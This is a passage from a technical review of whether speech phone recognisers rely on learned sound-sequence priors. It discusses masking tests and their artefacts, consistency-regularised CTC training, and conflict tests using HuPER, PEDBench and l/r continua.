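The paper's hypothesis is that the decoder has learned phonotactics and "smooths" unusual pronunciations towards likelier phone sequences, which would help on familiar Italian and hurt elsewhere. The Tusom2021 result fits this very well and the English result fits slightly. But the decoder helped on VoxAngeles, so whatever it has learned doesn't always hurt recognition of languages outside its training data.

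### How ZIPA could learn to fill gaps

ZIPA has no autoregressive decoder, so a wrong phone in its output can't cause another. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute its steep curve to consistency-regularised CTC (CR-CTC), which Yao, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *CR-CTC*, designed to make ordinary CTC recognisers more accurate. For each training recording, the method works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment.
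2. Mask random stretches of time and bands of frequency in each copy, independently.
3. Run both copies through the same encoder, and compute the usual CTC loss for each against the full transcript.
4. Add a penalty for every time step at which the two copies give different symbol probabilities.

In symbols:

L = ½ [L_CTC(a) + L_CTC(b)] + 0.2 · L_CR

L_CR = ½ Σₜ [KL(bₜ ‖ aₜ) + KL(aₜ ‖ bₜ)]

Here aₜ and bₜ are the symbol probabilities that the two copies give at time step t. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. In each term the first set is a fixed target, and training adjusts only the second.

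Suppose the *r* in "brick" is masked in copy a but audible in copy b. At the time step of the *r*, copy b gives *r* a probability of 90% and the blank symbol 10%, while copy a gives *r* 20% and the blank 80%. The first KL term is then 1.15. If copy a instead gave *r* 80% and the blank 20%, the term would fall to 0.04. Training therefore pushes the encoder to predict *r* from the surrounding sounds.

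The second term has the opposite effect, pushing the encoder's output for the copy with the audible *r* towards its output for the copy without it. The CTC loss favours the *r* because the transcript contains it for both copies. The encoder can therefore satisfy every part of the loss only by outputting *r* for both, which trains it to restore the missing sound without needing a decoder.

Yao and colleagues intended this effect. They write that masked prediction encourages a model to "exploit its implicit language modeling capability", and they increased time masking to strengthen this capability. Their standard recipe masks up to 15% of each recording. CR-CTC masks up to 37.5%, in stretches that can last a second, much longer than the gap left by a single silent phone.

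They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using word error rates on LibriSpeech's harder test set:

| Training | WER |
|---|---|
| Plain CTC | 6.02% |
| Plain CTC with more time masking | 6.28% |
| CR-CTC | 4.62% |
| CR-CTC, no penalty at unmasked time steps | 5.02% |
| CR-CTC, no penalty at masked time steps | 5.26% |

More masking made plain CTC slightly worse, so masking helps only when combined with the penalty. The penalty also helps more at masked time steps than at unmasked ones. Predicting missing sounds is evidently useful training. But these scores are for intact speech, so they don't show what the trained model outputs when the audio contains a silence.

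The wav2vec 2.0 models don't fit this account well, because they were also pretrained to predict hidden stretches of speech, yet their curve is among the flatter ones. This may be because they were trained to predict something different. In pretraining, wav2vec 2.0 learns to pick out the right internal speech unit, which has no phonetic symbol attached, whereas CR-CTC trains the output layer itself to produce a phone during a gap. That would explain why CR-CTC fills gaps and wav2vec 2.0 leaves them empty, but no experiment has tested it.

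ZIPA's encoder, Zipformer, is another possible explanation. It shortens the sequence in the middle of the network and lengthens it again afterwards. In Yao and colleagues' configuration, the shortest stage has one time step every 160 milliseconds. An average English word lasts about 250 milliseconds, so a single vector at that stage has to cover several phones, and a gap in one could easily disturb the others. POWSM-CTC differs from ZIPA in encoder and loss, so the masking experiment can't separate their effects. Training a Zipformer on IPAPack++ with plain CTC would separate them. The loss comparison in *An Empirical Recipe for Universal Phone Recognition* does not include CR-CTC.

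### Masking curves and ordinary error rates

Recognisers with steep curves do not all do badly on unfamiliar accents, although one might expect them to if a steep curve means that a recogniser relies on familiar patterns. POWSM and the ZIPA models all have steep curves. On the Speech Accent Archive, the ZIPA models are among the most accurate, with PFERs of 8.9% and 9.0%, while POWSM's PFER is 27.6%, against 10.0% for POWSM-CTC.

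Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that POWSM's decoder search breaks down on long recordings, and each speaker in the archive reads a whole paragraph. On L2-ARCTIC, where non-native speakers read single sentences, POWSM scores 11.3% and POWSM-CTC 10.3%. If accents were the main problem, the gap between the two models should be large on both sets. The 27.6% is therefore poor evidence of a phonotactic prior, though a good reason not to use POWSM on long recordings with its default settings.

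The results for languages outside the training data seem to suggest the opposite. POWSM averages 18.7% and POWSM-CTC 21.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that some language modelling may help by capturing sound patterns that languages share. These averages weight three test sets equally, although DoReCo covers 45 languages, VoxAngeles covers 95, and Tusom2021 contains only single words from one language.

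| Model | Masking curve | DoReCo | VoxAngeles | Tusom2021 | Average of three | Average without Tusom2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWSM | Steeper | 17.1% | 17.1% | 22.0% | 18.7% | 17.1% |
| ZIPA-CTC-NS | Steeper | 16.8% | 17.1% | 23.1% | 19.0% | 17.0% |
| ZIPA-CTC | Steeper | 18.0% | 17.0% | 23.7% | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Wav2Vec2Phoneme, English pretraining | Flatter | 17.8% | 15.7% | 24.9% | 19.5% | 16.8% |
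| Wav2Vec2Phoneme, multilingual pretraining | Flatter | 17.3% | 13.9% | 31.9% | 21.0% | 15.6% |
| MultiIPA | Flatter | 18.3% | 15.2% | 30.5% | 21.3% | 16.8% |
| POWSM-CTC | Flatter | 18.1% | 15.3% | 32.2% | 21.9% | 16.7% |

With Tusom2021 in the average, the models with steeper curves mostly perform better. Without it, every model from a flatter family outperforms every model from a steeper one, though some of the margins are tiny. Because one language can reverse the result, the averages are weak evidence for either conclusion.

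POWSM's advantage on unseen languages rests on one test set, Tusom2021, and also depends on how it searches for a transcript. Its 22.0% error rate there comes from a search that keeps the three best partial transcripts at each step and gives CTC a weight of 0.3. When the search kept only one partial transcript at the same weight, the error rate was 33.5%, slightly worse than POWSM-CTC's 32.2%. Raising the CTC weight to 0.9, still with one partial transcript, brought POWSM's error rate back down to 22.9%.

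POWSM-CTC is better than POWSM at listing which phones a language uses, a task that field linguists face early in their work on a new language. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected every phone that each model wrote for the DoReCo languages and compared these lists with the languages' true inventories. POWSM-CTC scored 57.7 and POWSM scored 48.7, where 100 is a perfect match. POWSM-CTC listed fewer phones that the languages don't have.

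The benchmark also tests how useful the transcripts are by training a small network to answer questions about a speaker from the phones alone. The masking curves are a poor guide to these results. Among all the transcripts tested, those from ZIPA-CTC-NS gave the best results on two of the three tests of disordered speech and the second best on the other. Bharadwaj and colleagues nevertheless write that ZIPA-CTC-NS underperforms on speech disorders, and connect this to its reliance on learned patterns. A transcript can show that a patient is hard to understand without recording every error faithfully.

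Another of these tests is to pick, from seven languages, the first language of someone speaking English. Transcripts from the wav2vec 2.0 models scored 38.0 to 50.5 out of 100. Those from the ZIPA models scored about 30, POWSM's 28.0 and POWSM-CTC's 29.8. POWSM-CTC has one of the flatter masking curves, but its transcripts contain no more information about accent than those of the models with steep curves trained on the same data.

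The networks did contain this information. The small network's score rose from 30.5 to 73.4 when its input was ZIPA-CTC's internal activity instead of ZIPA-CTC's transcripts. Part of that rise may come from cues such as voice quality, which phone transcripts don't record, and the two kinds of test are not strictly comparable. Even so, we would expect this pattern if dictionary labels had taught these models to write one phone for many different sounds, as with the tap in "water". Silencing the neighbours of such a phone would not reveal this problem.

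## What else could make errors rise when sound is removed?

A gap in a recording breaks up a familiar sequence of sounds, but it also removes audio that helps to identify the neighbouring phones and adds a silence that was not in the original speech. The lost audio or the added silence could raise the error rate even of a recogniser that had learned nothing about which sounds usually follow which, so a language prior is not the only possible explanation for a rising masking curve.

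### Neighbouring sounds overlap

Speakers begin moving the tongue and lips towards the next sound before they have finished the current one, an overlap phoneticians call coarticulation. *Temporal dynamics of coarticulatory cues to prediction* points out that a fricative such as *s* can last up to 200 milliseconds at the start of a word, and that it gives listeners hints about the vowel that follows.

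If a masking test silences the vowel in "see", the recogniser loses any cues the vowel carried about the *s*, so errors on audible phones can rise even if the recogniser uses no language prior. The *s* also keeps traces of the missing vowel, just as the vowel in "pin" keeps traces of a silenced *n*.

Those traces can be very informative. In *Identification of vowels in "vowelless" syllables*, Jenkins, Strange and Edman (1983) recorded nine vowels, each between two *b*'s, and silenced the middle 50% to 65% of every syllable. Listeners picked the vowel they thought the speaker had said.

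| What listeners heard | Errors |
|---|---|
| Whole syllable | 6.9% |
| Beginning and end, with silence between them | 7.6% |
| Beginning and end, joined without a gap | 30.4% |
| Beginning only | 45.6% |
| End only | 46.6% |

Removing the middle of the syllable made almost no difference, but closing the resulting gap quadrupled the errors. One likely reason is that the length of the gap showed how long the vowel had lasted, which helps distinguish English vowels. Masking tests leave the length of the recording unchanged, so they also preserve this clue.

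A phone recogniser in a masking test has less information than these listeners did. The beginnings and ends of the syllables included the glide from each *b* into the vowel and back, and a masking test would silence most of that glide along with the vowel. The listeners also had only nine answers to choose from. But Jenkins and Strange (1999) report in *Perception of dynamic information for vowels in syllable onsets and offsets* that people also identify such vowels accurately in sentences, so the effect isn't limited to isolated syllables.

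Speech networks also encode information about neighbouring sounds. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) examined a network's internal vector for a single time step in the middle of a phone. In the later layers, that vector encoded features of the phones on either side, such as whether the vocal folds were vibrating. The same method found no such information in an ordinary spectrum from that moment, so it must have come from elsewhere in the recording. A gap in the sound would therefore remove some of what the network normally encodes about the neighbours of a phone that is still audible. However, a network could use that information either to interpret overlapping sounds or to apply a prior.

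One control is to score only audible phones whose neighbours on both sides are also audible. With random gaps, that leaves 36% of the audible phones at a masking rate of 40%, and 9% at 70%. If errors on these phones still rise, overlap between direct neighbours cannot be the whole explanation. If they stop rising, the result is ambiguous, because phonotactic patterns also mostly concern adjacent sounds. *On the Use/Misuse of the Term 'Phoneme' (2019)* points out that coarticulation can span whole syllables, so the control is also incomplete.

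### Silence can sound like a consonant

To say *p*, *t* or *k*, a speaker briefly blocks the flow of air, which produces a short silence. Listeners use that silence to recognise the consonant. Researchers have known since 1961 that inserting a short silence after the *s* in "slit" makes listeners hear "split".

Samuels and Vaux (2020) repeated this experiment in *silence-cued stop perception*, using silences of up to 160 milliseconds. On average, listeners first reported a consonant when the silence reached 45 to 50 milliseconds. In a second experiment, they inserted silence into words such as "sit" and "sat". Listeners still reported a plain *s* in 75% of responses with 30 milliseconds of silence, 37% with 60 and 16% with 120.

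A masking test can create the same conditions by accident. Silencing the *l* in "slit" leaves an *s*, a gap and "it", which a listener could easily hear as "spit". Many single-phone gaps are long enough to have this effect. Under the strict scoring rule of Bharadwaj and colleagues, a recogniser that wrote "spit" would make one insertion against three reference phones, even if it had no prior.

People might also hear "split" because they expect a word, and "slit" with a silence in it is not one. But the next most common response was "stlit", although no English word begins with *stl*. Word frequency only partly influenced the responses in the second experiment. "State" is about 700 times as common as "spate" in the corpus that Samuels and Vaux used, yet when they put silence into "sate", listeners reported *p* about 140 times and *t* about 80 times.

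These results come from people, but a recogniser trained on human speech could learn the same link between short silences and stop consonants. If so, it should mostly fill gaps with stops, whatever the missing phone was. Bharadwaj and colleagues do not report which phones their models inserted, and listing them would be an easy first check.

A fuller control is to fill the gaps with noise instead of silence, though this slightly changes the question. Silence is good evidence that nobody produced a vowel, so a recogniser that restores one in a silent gap is going against the sound. Restoring a vowel may be reasonable when the gap contains noise, because the noise could be covering one. People also restore speech hidden by noise. When Richard Warren replaced a short section of speech with a cough, listeners did not notice that anything was missing.

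Noise also has side effects. When Jenkins and colleagues filled their silent gaps with a recorded "sh" sound, errors rose from 7.6% to 18.7%. They suggest that the hiss either drowned out useful traces at the edges of the gaps or distracted listeners because it resembled speech. White noise doesn't resemble speech, but it may still drown out those traces. In *Multimodal Speech Recognition with Unstructured Audio Masking (2020)*, recognisers trained on masked speech restored fewer missing words when the words were replaced with white noise than with silence. It is therefore best to run the test with both silence and white noise. If the same models have the steepest error curves each time, the link between silence and stop consonants is unlikely to explain the steepness.

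### Gaps are unlike the training data

Training data includes plenty of pauses, but real pauses contain breath and room noise and rarely fall mid-word. A silenced phone is a run of exact zeros with an abrupt edge on each side. A recogniser might make errors simply because its training data contained nothing like this.

Researchers who study image recognition often test what a network relies on by blanking out parts of a picture, so they have examined this problem in detail. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant colour. A network that was right on 76.7% of intact pictures was right on only 0.5% of these. When they trained new networks on pictures with 90% of the pixels missing, accuracy was 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the network's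 unfamiliarity with such pictures, because the remaining pixels held enough information for the new networks to classify most pictures correctly.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed that these errors are systematic. After they blacked out random squares in a picture of a flatworm, a standard network classified it as a crossword puzzle. When a quarter of a picture was blacked out, the network's new answers usually had little to do with the original object. Training with half of each picture removed made the answers much more stable. So did switching to a transformer, which can process the visible squares alone.

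Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that the distortion caused by removing parts of an input depends strongly on how much is missing. In one of their examples, a network that correctly detected a brain tumour in a scan switched to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out, although the tumour was still visible. If speech recognisers behave similarly, unfamiliar gaps could on their own make errors rise with the masking rate. An artefact that added the same number of errors at every masking rate would instead raise the whole curve without making it steeper.

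The effect is probably smaller in speech, because recognisers are trained on recordings that contain some silence, whereas a network trained on photographs has had no exposure to black squares. When Borgholt and colleagues cropped words out of sentences, they added the silence from the start and end of the original recording to each clip because the models performed better with it. This is weak evidence that a recording's layout affects recognition.

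The most direct remedy is to include masked speech in the training data, as Zhao and Bell did with 10% of theirs. They expected this to have little effect on any language prior, but acknowledged that random gaps also smooth out the language patterns in the training data. Hooker and colleagues discuss a more basic drawback of retraining, which is that the new model is not the one the researchers wanted to explain and may have learned to use different information.

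Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct its output scores instead:

corrected scores = Wz + b

Here z is the list of scores the network gives the possible answers, and W and b are numbers fitted so that the corrected answers on masked inputs match the network's answers on intact ones. The paper recommends a separate correction for each masking rate. On medical images, text and tables, this often worked at least as well as retraining. It would be risky in a test for language priors, though, because b adds a fixed amount to each answer's score, whatever the input. In a phone recogniser, this would act as a new prior favouring some phones over others.

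In another control, researchers keep the number and lengths of the gaps but move them to random positions, so many begin or end in the middle of a phone. They then score only the phones that no gap touches. These recordings have as much silence and as many abrupt edges as before, but fewer phones are completely missing, so the recogniser can still work out more of the sequence. If errors rise just as fast, the broken sequence is probably not the main cause.

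*Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition (2022)* offers a model for such a test. It interrupts speech with silence or noise in a set share of time windows, at several window lengths, regardless of where phones or words fall. The recognisers it compares respond differently, and a transformer that takes the raw waveform as input behaves most like human listeners. Architectures can therefore differ in how they handle interruptions even when these don't follow linguistic units.

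### Some models have practised filling gaps

Many recognisers do encounter missing audio in training. SpecAugment, which Google researchers introduced in 2019, hides random stretches of time and random bands of frequency in the spectrogram while leaving the transcript complete. This makes recognisers more robust, and it also trains them to transcribe sounds that are missing from the input. The hidden parts are usually filled with the spectrogram's average value rather than digital silence, so the silence used in a masking test may still be unlike the training data of a model trained with SpecAugment.

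Masked pre-training gives similar practice without transcripts. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) sorted short pieces of speech into clusters of similar sounds and trained a network to predict the clusters for masked stretches. Choi and colleagues measured how well such networks fill gaps of about 205 milliseconds by comparing the internal vectors for a hidden stretch with those for the same stretch when audible. The match improved up to the last layer in HuBERT and a related network, WavLM, but peaked in a middle layer in wav2vec 2.0.

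This may help explain why the wav2vec 2.0 phone recognisers had some of the flatter curves in the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, despite their masked pre-training. If the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 discard some of the filled-in information, less of it reaches the output. But those recognisers were then trained on phone transcripts, which could have changed the last layers. Testing a phone recogniser built on HuBERT would show whether the difference matters.

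*Looking Enhances Listening* (2020) silenced words in the training recordings and trained the model to write them anyway. Silence then worked like a special symbol for a missing word.

Under strict scoring, training a recogniser to restore missing words makes errors rise faster as sound is removed. Under Zhao and Bell's optional scoring, this training may make errors rise more slowly by improving recognition of the audible words.

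Differences in how much the models trained on masked audio could also affect the comparison between CTC and joint training. ESPnet recipes like the joint model's typically include SpecAugment, which masks parts of the input during training, but the description of the training does not mention it for either model, so it is unclear whether both were trained with it.

To control for earlier training on masked speech, researchers could give every model the same short period of extra training on the same masked recordings, ideally once with the silenced sounds in the transcripts and once without them. Models that still differ after both versions probably differ in something other than how much masked speech they were trained on. But training a model to leave gaps empty would not remove its language prior, and might only hide one of the prior's effects.

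### Attention can lose its place

An attention-based decoder has to find the right part of the recording for each symbol. Silent gaps look much alike, so after one of them the decoder could resume in the wrong place. It might skip audible speech, transcribe some of it twice, stop early, or repeat a phrase until it reaches a length limit. Whisper repeated phrases in this way in the masking tests by Ginjala and colleagues.

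A few such failures can dominate an average. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested two large audio language models, which also write one symbol at a time, on intact speech from the DoReCo languages. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 86% of transcripts had phonetic feature error rates below 50%, and only 1% had rates above 100%. Yet the average was 105.3%, mostly because of a small number of outputs with long insertions or repetitions.

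The same could happen to a masking curve. Suppose, to invent an example, that a test has 100 recordings with 40 audible phones each, and a gap in one recording sets off a loop of 400 extra phones. The loop adds 400 errors to the 4,000 reference phones, which raises the overall error rate by 10 percentage points even though the other 99 recordings are unaffected. If longer silences trigger more loops, the curve rises with the masking rate. Although a loop depends on the decoder's earlier output, repeating one phrase 50 times does not reflect a pattern of English.

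Separate counts of insertions, deletions and substitutions would help identify these failures. Loops produce many insertions in a few recordings, whereas ordinary restoration produces one or two in many gaps. A decoder that skips ahead leaves a run of deletions after a gap. A phonotactic prior that overrides the sound of an audible phone produces a substitution, usually replacing the phone with a more likely one. Reporting the median error rate per recording alongside the overall rate would also show how much the overall rate depends on a few extreme recordings.

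### Making the artefacts cancel out

All of these controls leave something out, and some add problems of their own. An alternative is to accept the artefacts and design the test so that they cancel. The following design is a suggestion, not an established method:

1. Train a small phone-level language model on the transcripts from which the recogniser learned.
2. Use it to pick two groups of target phones in the test recordings. In one group the neighbouring phones make the target likely, and in the other they make it unlikely.
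3. Match the groups for the target phone itself, its length, the kinds of sounds around it and the speaker.
4. Silence neighbours of the targets at the same masking rates in both groups, always leaving the targets audible.
5. Fit a slope to the errors on the targets in each group, and subtract one slope from the other.

If the recogniser relies on a language prior, masking should affect the groups in opposite ways. In the earlier example with a mumbled sound, the recogniser gave the correct phone a probability of 99% for "brick" and 6% for "bnick". If silencing the *b* makes *r* and *n* equally likely under the prior, both probabilities become 75%, the figure for the sound alone. Masking then makes "brick" harder to recognise and "bnick" easier. Artefacts such as abrupt edges should make both harder.

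The table shows invented results for two recognisers, assuming that errors rise in a straight line.

| Recogniser | Sequences | Error at p = 0 | Error at p = 0.40 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on a prior | Predictable | 4% | 14% | 25 |
| Relies on a prior | Unpredictable | 16% | 18% | 5 |
| Affected only by artefacts | Predictable | 10% | 16% | 15 |
| Affected only by artefacts | Unpredictable | 10% | 16% | 15 |

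An ordinary masking test with equal numbers of both kinds of sequence would not distinguish these recognisers, because each one's error rate would rise from 10% to 16%, with a slope of 15. But the slopes for predictable and unpredictable sequences differ by 20 for the first recogniser and by zero for the second.

The comparison is weakest in assuming that artefacts affect both groups equally. People tend to pronounce familiar sequences faster and with more overlap between sounds, so a gap may remove more acoustic evidence from them. Matching phone lengths helps with this, and so would using recordings of careful reading. Recognisers have also had more training on the sounds of common sequences. If one group starts with far more errors than the other, equal damage may not produce equal rises in the error rate, so it would be sensible to repeat the comparison on targets whose error rates were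 similar before masking.

### What fills the gaps?

The phones that a recogniser outputs in the gaps provide a second check. For each gap, the phone-level language model can predict the most likely phone from the sounds on both sides. Often this prediction will match the silenced phone, and the recogniser's output then doesn't show how it arrived at that phone. The check is informative only in gaps where the prediction and the silenced phone differ.

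Suppose two recognisers each restore 1,000 phones in such gaps. These numbers are also invented.

| Phone written in the gap | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| The language model's best guess | 550 | 120 |
| The phone that was silenced | 150 | 480 |
| Some other stop consonant | 100 | 300 |
| Anything else | 200 | 100 |

Researchers can estimate how many matches would occur by chance by shuffling the language model's guesses among the gaps. If that gives about 100 matches, recogniser A agrees with the language model far more often than chance, and B only slightly more often. B's restorations then look more like the result of coarticulation and of silences that resemble stop consonants.

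B could still have a prior that the small language model lacks. If it recognises a word from the rest of the sentence, it can restore the silenced phone even where the neighbouring phones make a different one more likely. Slightly wider gaps would help separate the two explanations, because they remove more of the acoustic traces but leave most of the sentence. If B then stops restoring the right phones, it was probably relying on the traces.

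### Why a flat curve can hide a prior

A flat curve is weak evidence that a recogniser has no prior, because the opposite effects on predictable and unpredictable sequences can cancel. If artefacts added no errors in the first invented example, the error rate of the recogniser with a prior would rise from 4% to 8% on predictable sequences and fall from 16% to 12% on unpredictable ones. With equal numbers of both, its average error rate would stay at 10%.

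Clear recordings can also make a prior hard to detect. If the sound favours the *r* in "brick" by 200 to 1 and the prior favours it by 50 to 1, the recogniser gives the *r* a probability of 99.99%. Without the prior, the probability is still 99.5%, so losing the context barely affects the error rate. If the sound favoured the *n* in "bnick" just as strongly, the same prior would produce an error probability of 20%, but a test on ordinary speech contains few such words. Repeating the masking test with background noise throughout the recordings would weaken the acoustic evidence and make the prior easier to detect.

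Some priors do not depend on context. A general preference for common phones and the habit of writing *t* for every tap both stay the same when the neighbouring sounds are silenced. Other priors may draw on so much context that a few gaps have little effect. Hooker and colleagues describe the same problem with images, where accuracy may not fall until every part that carries the same information is gone. The error curve of a recogniser that uses the whole sentence could therefore be flat at low masking rates and steep at higher ones, so a test that stops at 40% might miss its prior.

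## What happens when the sound contradicts the expected pattern?

A conflict test uses a complete recording in which the speaker says something that the language prior makes unlikely, such as "bnick". The output shows whether the acoustic evidence or the prior was stronger. Masking shows what a recogniser outputs when it gets no sound, which may differ from what it outputs when the sound is unexpected.

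In logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes a sum. For a choice between *r* and *n*:

log [p(r|x) / p(n|x)] = log [p(x|r) / p(x|n)] + log [p(r) / p(n)]

The first term on the right is the acoustic evidence and the second is the prior. Silencing the phone brings the first term close to zero, so the output shows which phone the prior favours, but not how much acoustic evidence would override it. A recogniser could write *r* in every gap after *b* and still write *n* whenever the recording contains a clear one. When the sound conflicts with the prior, the two terms have opposite signs, and the output shows which is larger in magnitude. Speech therapists need to know how a recogniser handles such conflicts because their patients' errors are audible sounds rather than silent gaps.

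Conflict tests also avoid most artefacts caused by silence, since they add no gaps and remove no neighbouring sounds. Suitable material is hard to find because clear conflicts are rare in ordinary recordings and someone has to establish exactly which sounds the speaker produced. Researchers therefore often synthesise the conflicts.

### Two transcriptions of one recording

*HuPER* includes a small test of this kind, built around three habits of casual English:

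- **Glottalisation:** a catch in the throat replaces a *t*, as in "my kitten".
- **Flaps:** a quick tap of the tongue replaces a *t* or *d*, as in "water bottle".
- **Reduced stop clusters:** the speaker drops a stop consonant between other consonants, so that "last Sunday" becomes "las Sunday".

The researchers synthesised ten short phrases for each habit and checked by listening which phones each recording contained. Every recording then had two transcriptions, the realised one and the canonical one. A CTC model can compute the probability of any transcription by adding up its alignments, so the test can compare these two directly, whatever the model would have written by itself:

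Δ = log p(y_can|x) / |y_can| − log p(y_real|x) / |y_real|

Here y_can is the canonical sequence, y_real is the realised one, and |y| is the number of phones in a sequence. A positive Δ means the model favours the canonical form over the sounds in the recording. The test compared HuPER's recogniser with a baseline built on XLSR, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0.

| Habit | Median Δ, XLSR baseline | Canonical form favoured | Median Δ, HuPER | Canonical form favoured |
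|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glottalisation | +0.889 | 7 of 10 | −1.018 | 0 of 10 |
| Flaps | −0.459 | 3 of 10 | −0.768 | 0 of 10 |
| Reduced stop clusters | +0.413 | 9 of 10 | −0.424 | 2 of 10 |

The baseline favours the canonical form in 19 of 30 recordings, while HuPER does so in 2. The preference can be strong. If both transcriptions had seven phones, a Δ of +0.889 would make the canonical one about 500 times as likely as the correct one.

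Both recognisers are CTC models, so CTC training does not prevent a model from favouring a word's dictionary form over an audible pronunciation. The wav2vec 2.0 phone recognisers also had some of the flatter masking curves, so a model can leave gaps empty and still favour the dictionary form. The training labels are a likely reason for the difference between the two models. HuPER learned from human transcripts and from dictionary pronunciations that a second network had corrected using the audio.

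Dividing by the number of phones biases the comparison towards the canonical form in reduced clusters, because that form is longer. Suppose a model assigns a log probability of −9.0 to the nine phones of canonical "last Sunday" and −8.4 to the eight phones of the realised form. The realised form is nearly twice as likely, but the scores per phone are −1.00 for the canonical form and −1.05 for the realised form, so Δ is +0.05, which counts as a preference for the canonical form. The bias grows as both sequences become less probable, so it could inflate the baseline's 9 out of 10 if that model was poorly suited to the synthetic speech. The bias is smaller for glottalisation and flaps, which mostly replace one phone with another.

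The test also can't identify the source of a preference. If the symbol for a glottal stop was rare in training, a recogniser will give a low probability to any sequence containing one, whatever the neighbouring sounds are. This prior about symbols need not involve phonotactics. The result is good evidence that a CTC model can favour the expected pattern over the sound, but with only 30 synthetic phrases and one baseline, it is poor evidence of how common this is.

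### The same error with more context

If a recogniser uses context to repair pronunciation errors, it should repair more of them when it has more context. *PEDBench* allows this comparison because it includes synthesised recordings of the same mispronounced word alone, in a sentence and in a passage. Each word has one wrong or missing phone, and the error is the same in all three recordings. The benchmark retains 361 complete sets of three. The table shows the share of errors that each model transcribed as pronounced.

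| Model | Word | Sentence | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuPER | 89% | 87% | 89% |
| Wav2Vec2Phoneme, multilingual pretraining | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| ZIPA-CTC | 79% | 82% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, fine-tuned on TIMIT | 86% | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | 72% | 58% | 49% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72% | 24% | 16% |

Gemini caught most of the pronunciation errors in single words but few in passages. It mistranscribed 8% to 9% of correctly pronounced phones at all three recording lengths, so longer recordings didn't make its transcription worse in general. It therefore seems to infer the intended word from the surrounding words and then write that word's usual phones.

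The three CTC models at the top of the table show no such decline. Neither does Qwen2.5-Omni, although it is a speech-language model that generates one symbol at a time, as Gemini does. Even before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Omni's share was 66% for words and 70% for passages. An autoregressive decoder therefore doesn't necessarily repair more errors when it has more context.

Masking left open whether ZIPA overrides audible phones as well as filling gaps. In this test, extra context did not make it override them more often. On real accented speech, however, ZIPA leans towards the canonical form. In L2-ARCTIC, it wrote the canonical phone for 72% of mispronounced phones, compared with 44% for the multilingual Wav2Vec2Phoneme. It also got only 7% of correctly pronounced phones wrong, compared with 15%, as one would expect of a model that favours standard pronunciations more strongly.

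The 72% includes some borderline cases. When phonetically trained annotators transcribed 100 of the L2-ARCTIC recordings again, they wrote the canonical phone for 49% of the supposed mispronunciations. Many of these sounds evidently lie between two phones, so a recogniser that writes the canonical one is not clearly wrong.

Slips of the tongue create natural conflicts between the sound and the expected word, with varying amounts of acoustic evidence. Speakers sometimes break off a wrong word before finishing it, as in "mov-" for "book". Alderete and colleagues found that WhisperX wrote the intended word 43 percentage points more often for these unfinished words than for complete wrong words. Bayes' rule predicts this, since part of a word is weaker evidence than a whole one. But speakers who break off often go on to say the right word, so the recording may contain it. Self-correction raised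 the rate by only 11 points across all word errors, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Sounds between "l" and "r"

A more controlled approach is to vary the acoustic evidence in small steps and find where it outweighs the prior. Massaro and Cohen did this with human listeners, using sounds graded from *l* to *r*. Because an English prior favours *r* after *t* and *l* after *s*, the switch from *l* to *r* should come earlier after *t* than after *s*.

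De Heer Kloots and Zuidema repeated the experiment with Wav2Vec2 in 2024. They synthesised "lih" and "rih" in two voices, put *t*, *s* or *v* in front, and produced 11 steps between each pair, numbered 0 to 10. Most of their tests used a version fine-tuned with CTC to write English letters. This model's preference switched from *l* to *r* at step 5 with no consonant in front, at step 4 after *t*, and at step 6 after *s*.

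The shift was small, and the clear sounds at either end still determined the answer. This model preferred *r* to *l* after *s* when the *r* was clear, even though no English word begins with *sr*. Context mattered most for the ambiguous sounds in the middle, as it does for people. However, the experiment forced a choice between two letters, and for some ambiguous sounds the model's most likely output was a third letter.

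To find where the effect arises, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema compared the network's internal vectors for each intermediate sound with those for the clear *l* and *r* at the ends:

similarity to *r* = 1 − D(X, R) / [D(X, R) + D(X, L)]

D is the cosine distance between two vectors, X is the intermediate sound, and R and L are the clear ones. The result is 0.5 when X is equally far from both. In the first of the 12 transformer layers, the preceding consonant made no difference. Its effect appeared around the fourth layer and lasted until the output.

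The bias also appeared, more weakly, in a version of the network that had never been trained on text. Predicting hidden stretches of English speech was apparently enough to produce it, and fine-tuning strengthened it. It was absent in an untrained network and in one pretrained on everyday sounds other than speech. A CTC model can therefore have a prior that its encoder learned before CTC training began.

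Phonotactics is a plausible explanation, but a preceding sound can also change how listeners interpret the next one for acoustic reasons. Japanese quail adjust for the overlap between neighbouring speech sounds, presumably without having learned English phonotactics. The network pretrained on everyday sounds is only a partial control because it lacks experience of speech in any language. A network trained on a language that allows both *tl* and *sr* would be a better control.

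Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026), in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, found that the pretraining result doesn't extend to every kind of context. They tested two Wav2Vec2 models on Mandarin, where the pitch of a syllable distinguishes words. Each syllable affects the pitch of the next, and listeners compensate for this. Using about 192,000 synthetic recordings, they found no such compensation in the internal vectors of the model trained only on untranscribed speech, and a weak effect, unlike the human one, after fine-tuning. Mandarin allows all the tone sequences they used, so the study tested adjustment to overlapping sounds, which a network could lack while still having a phonotactic prior. The result is still a reason not to generalise from one pair of English consonants.

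### When the recogniser should depart from the sound

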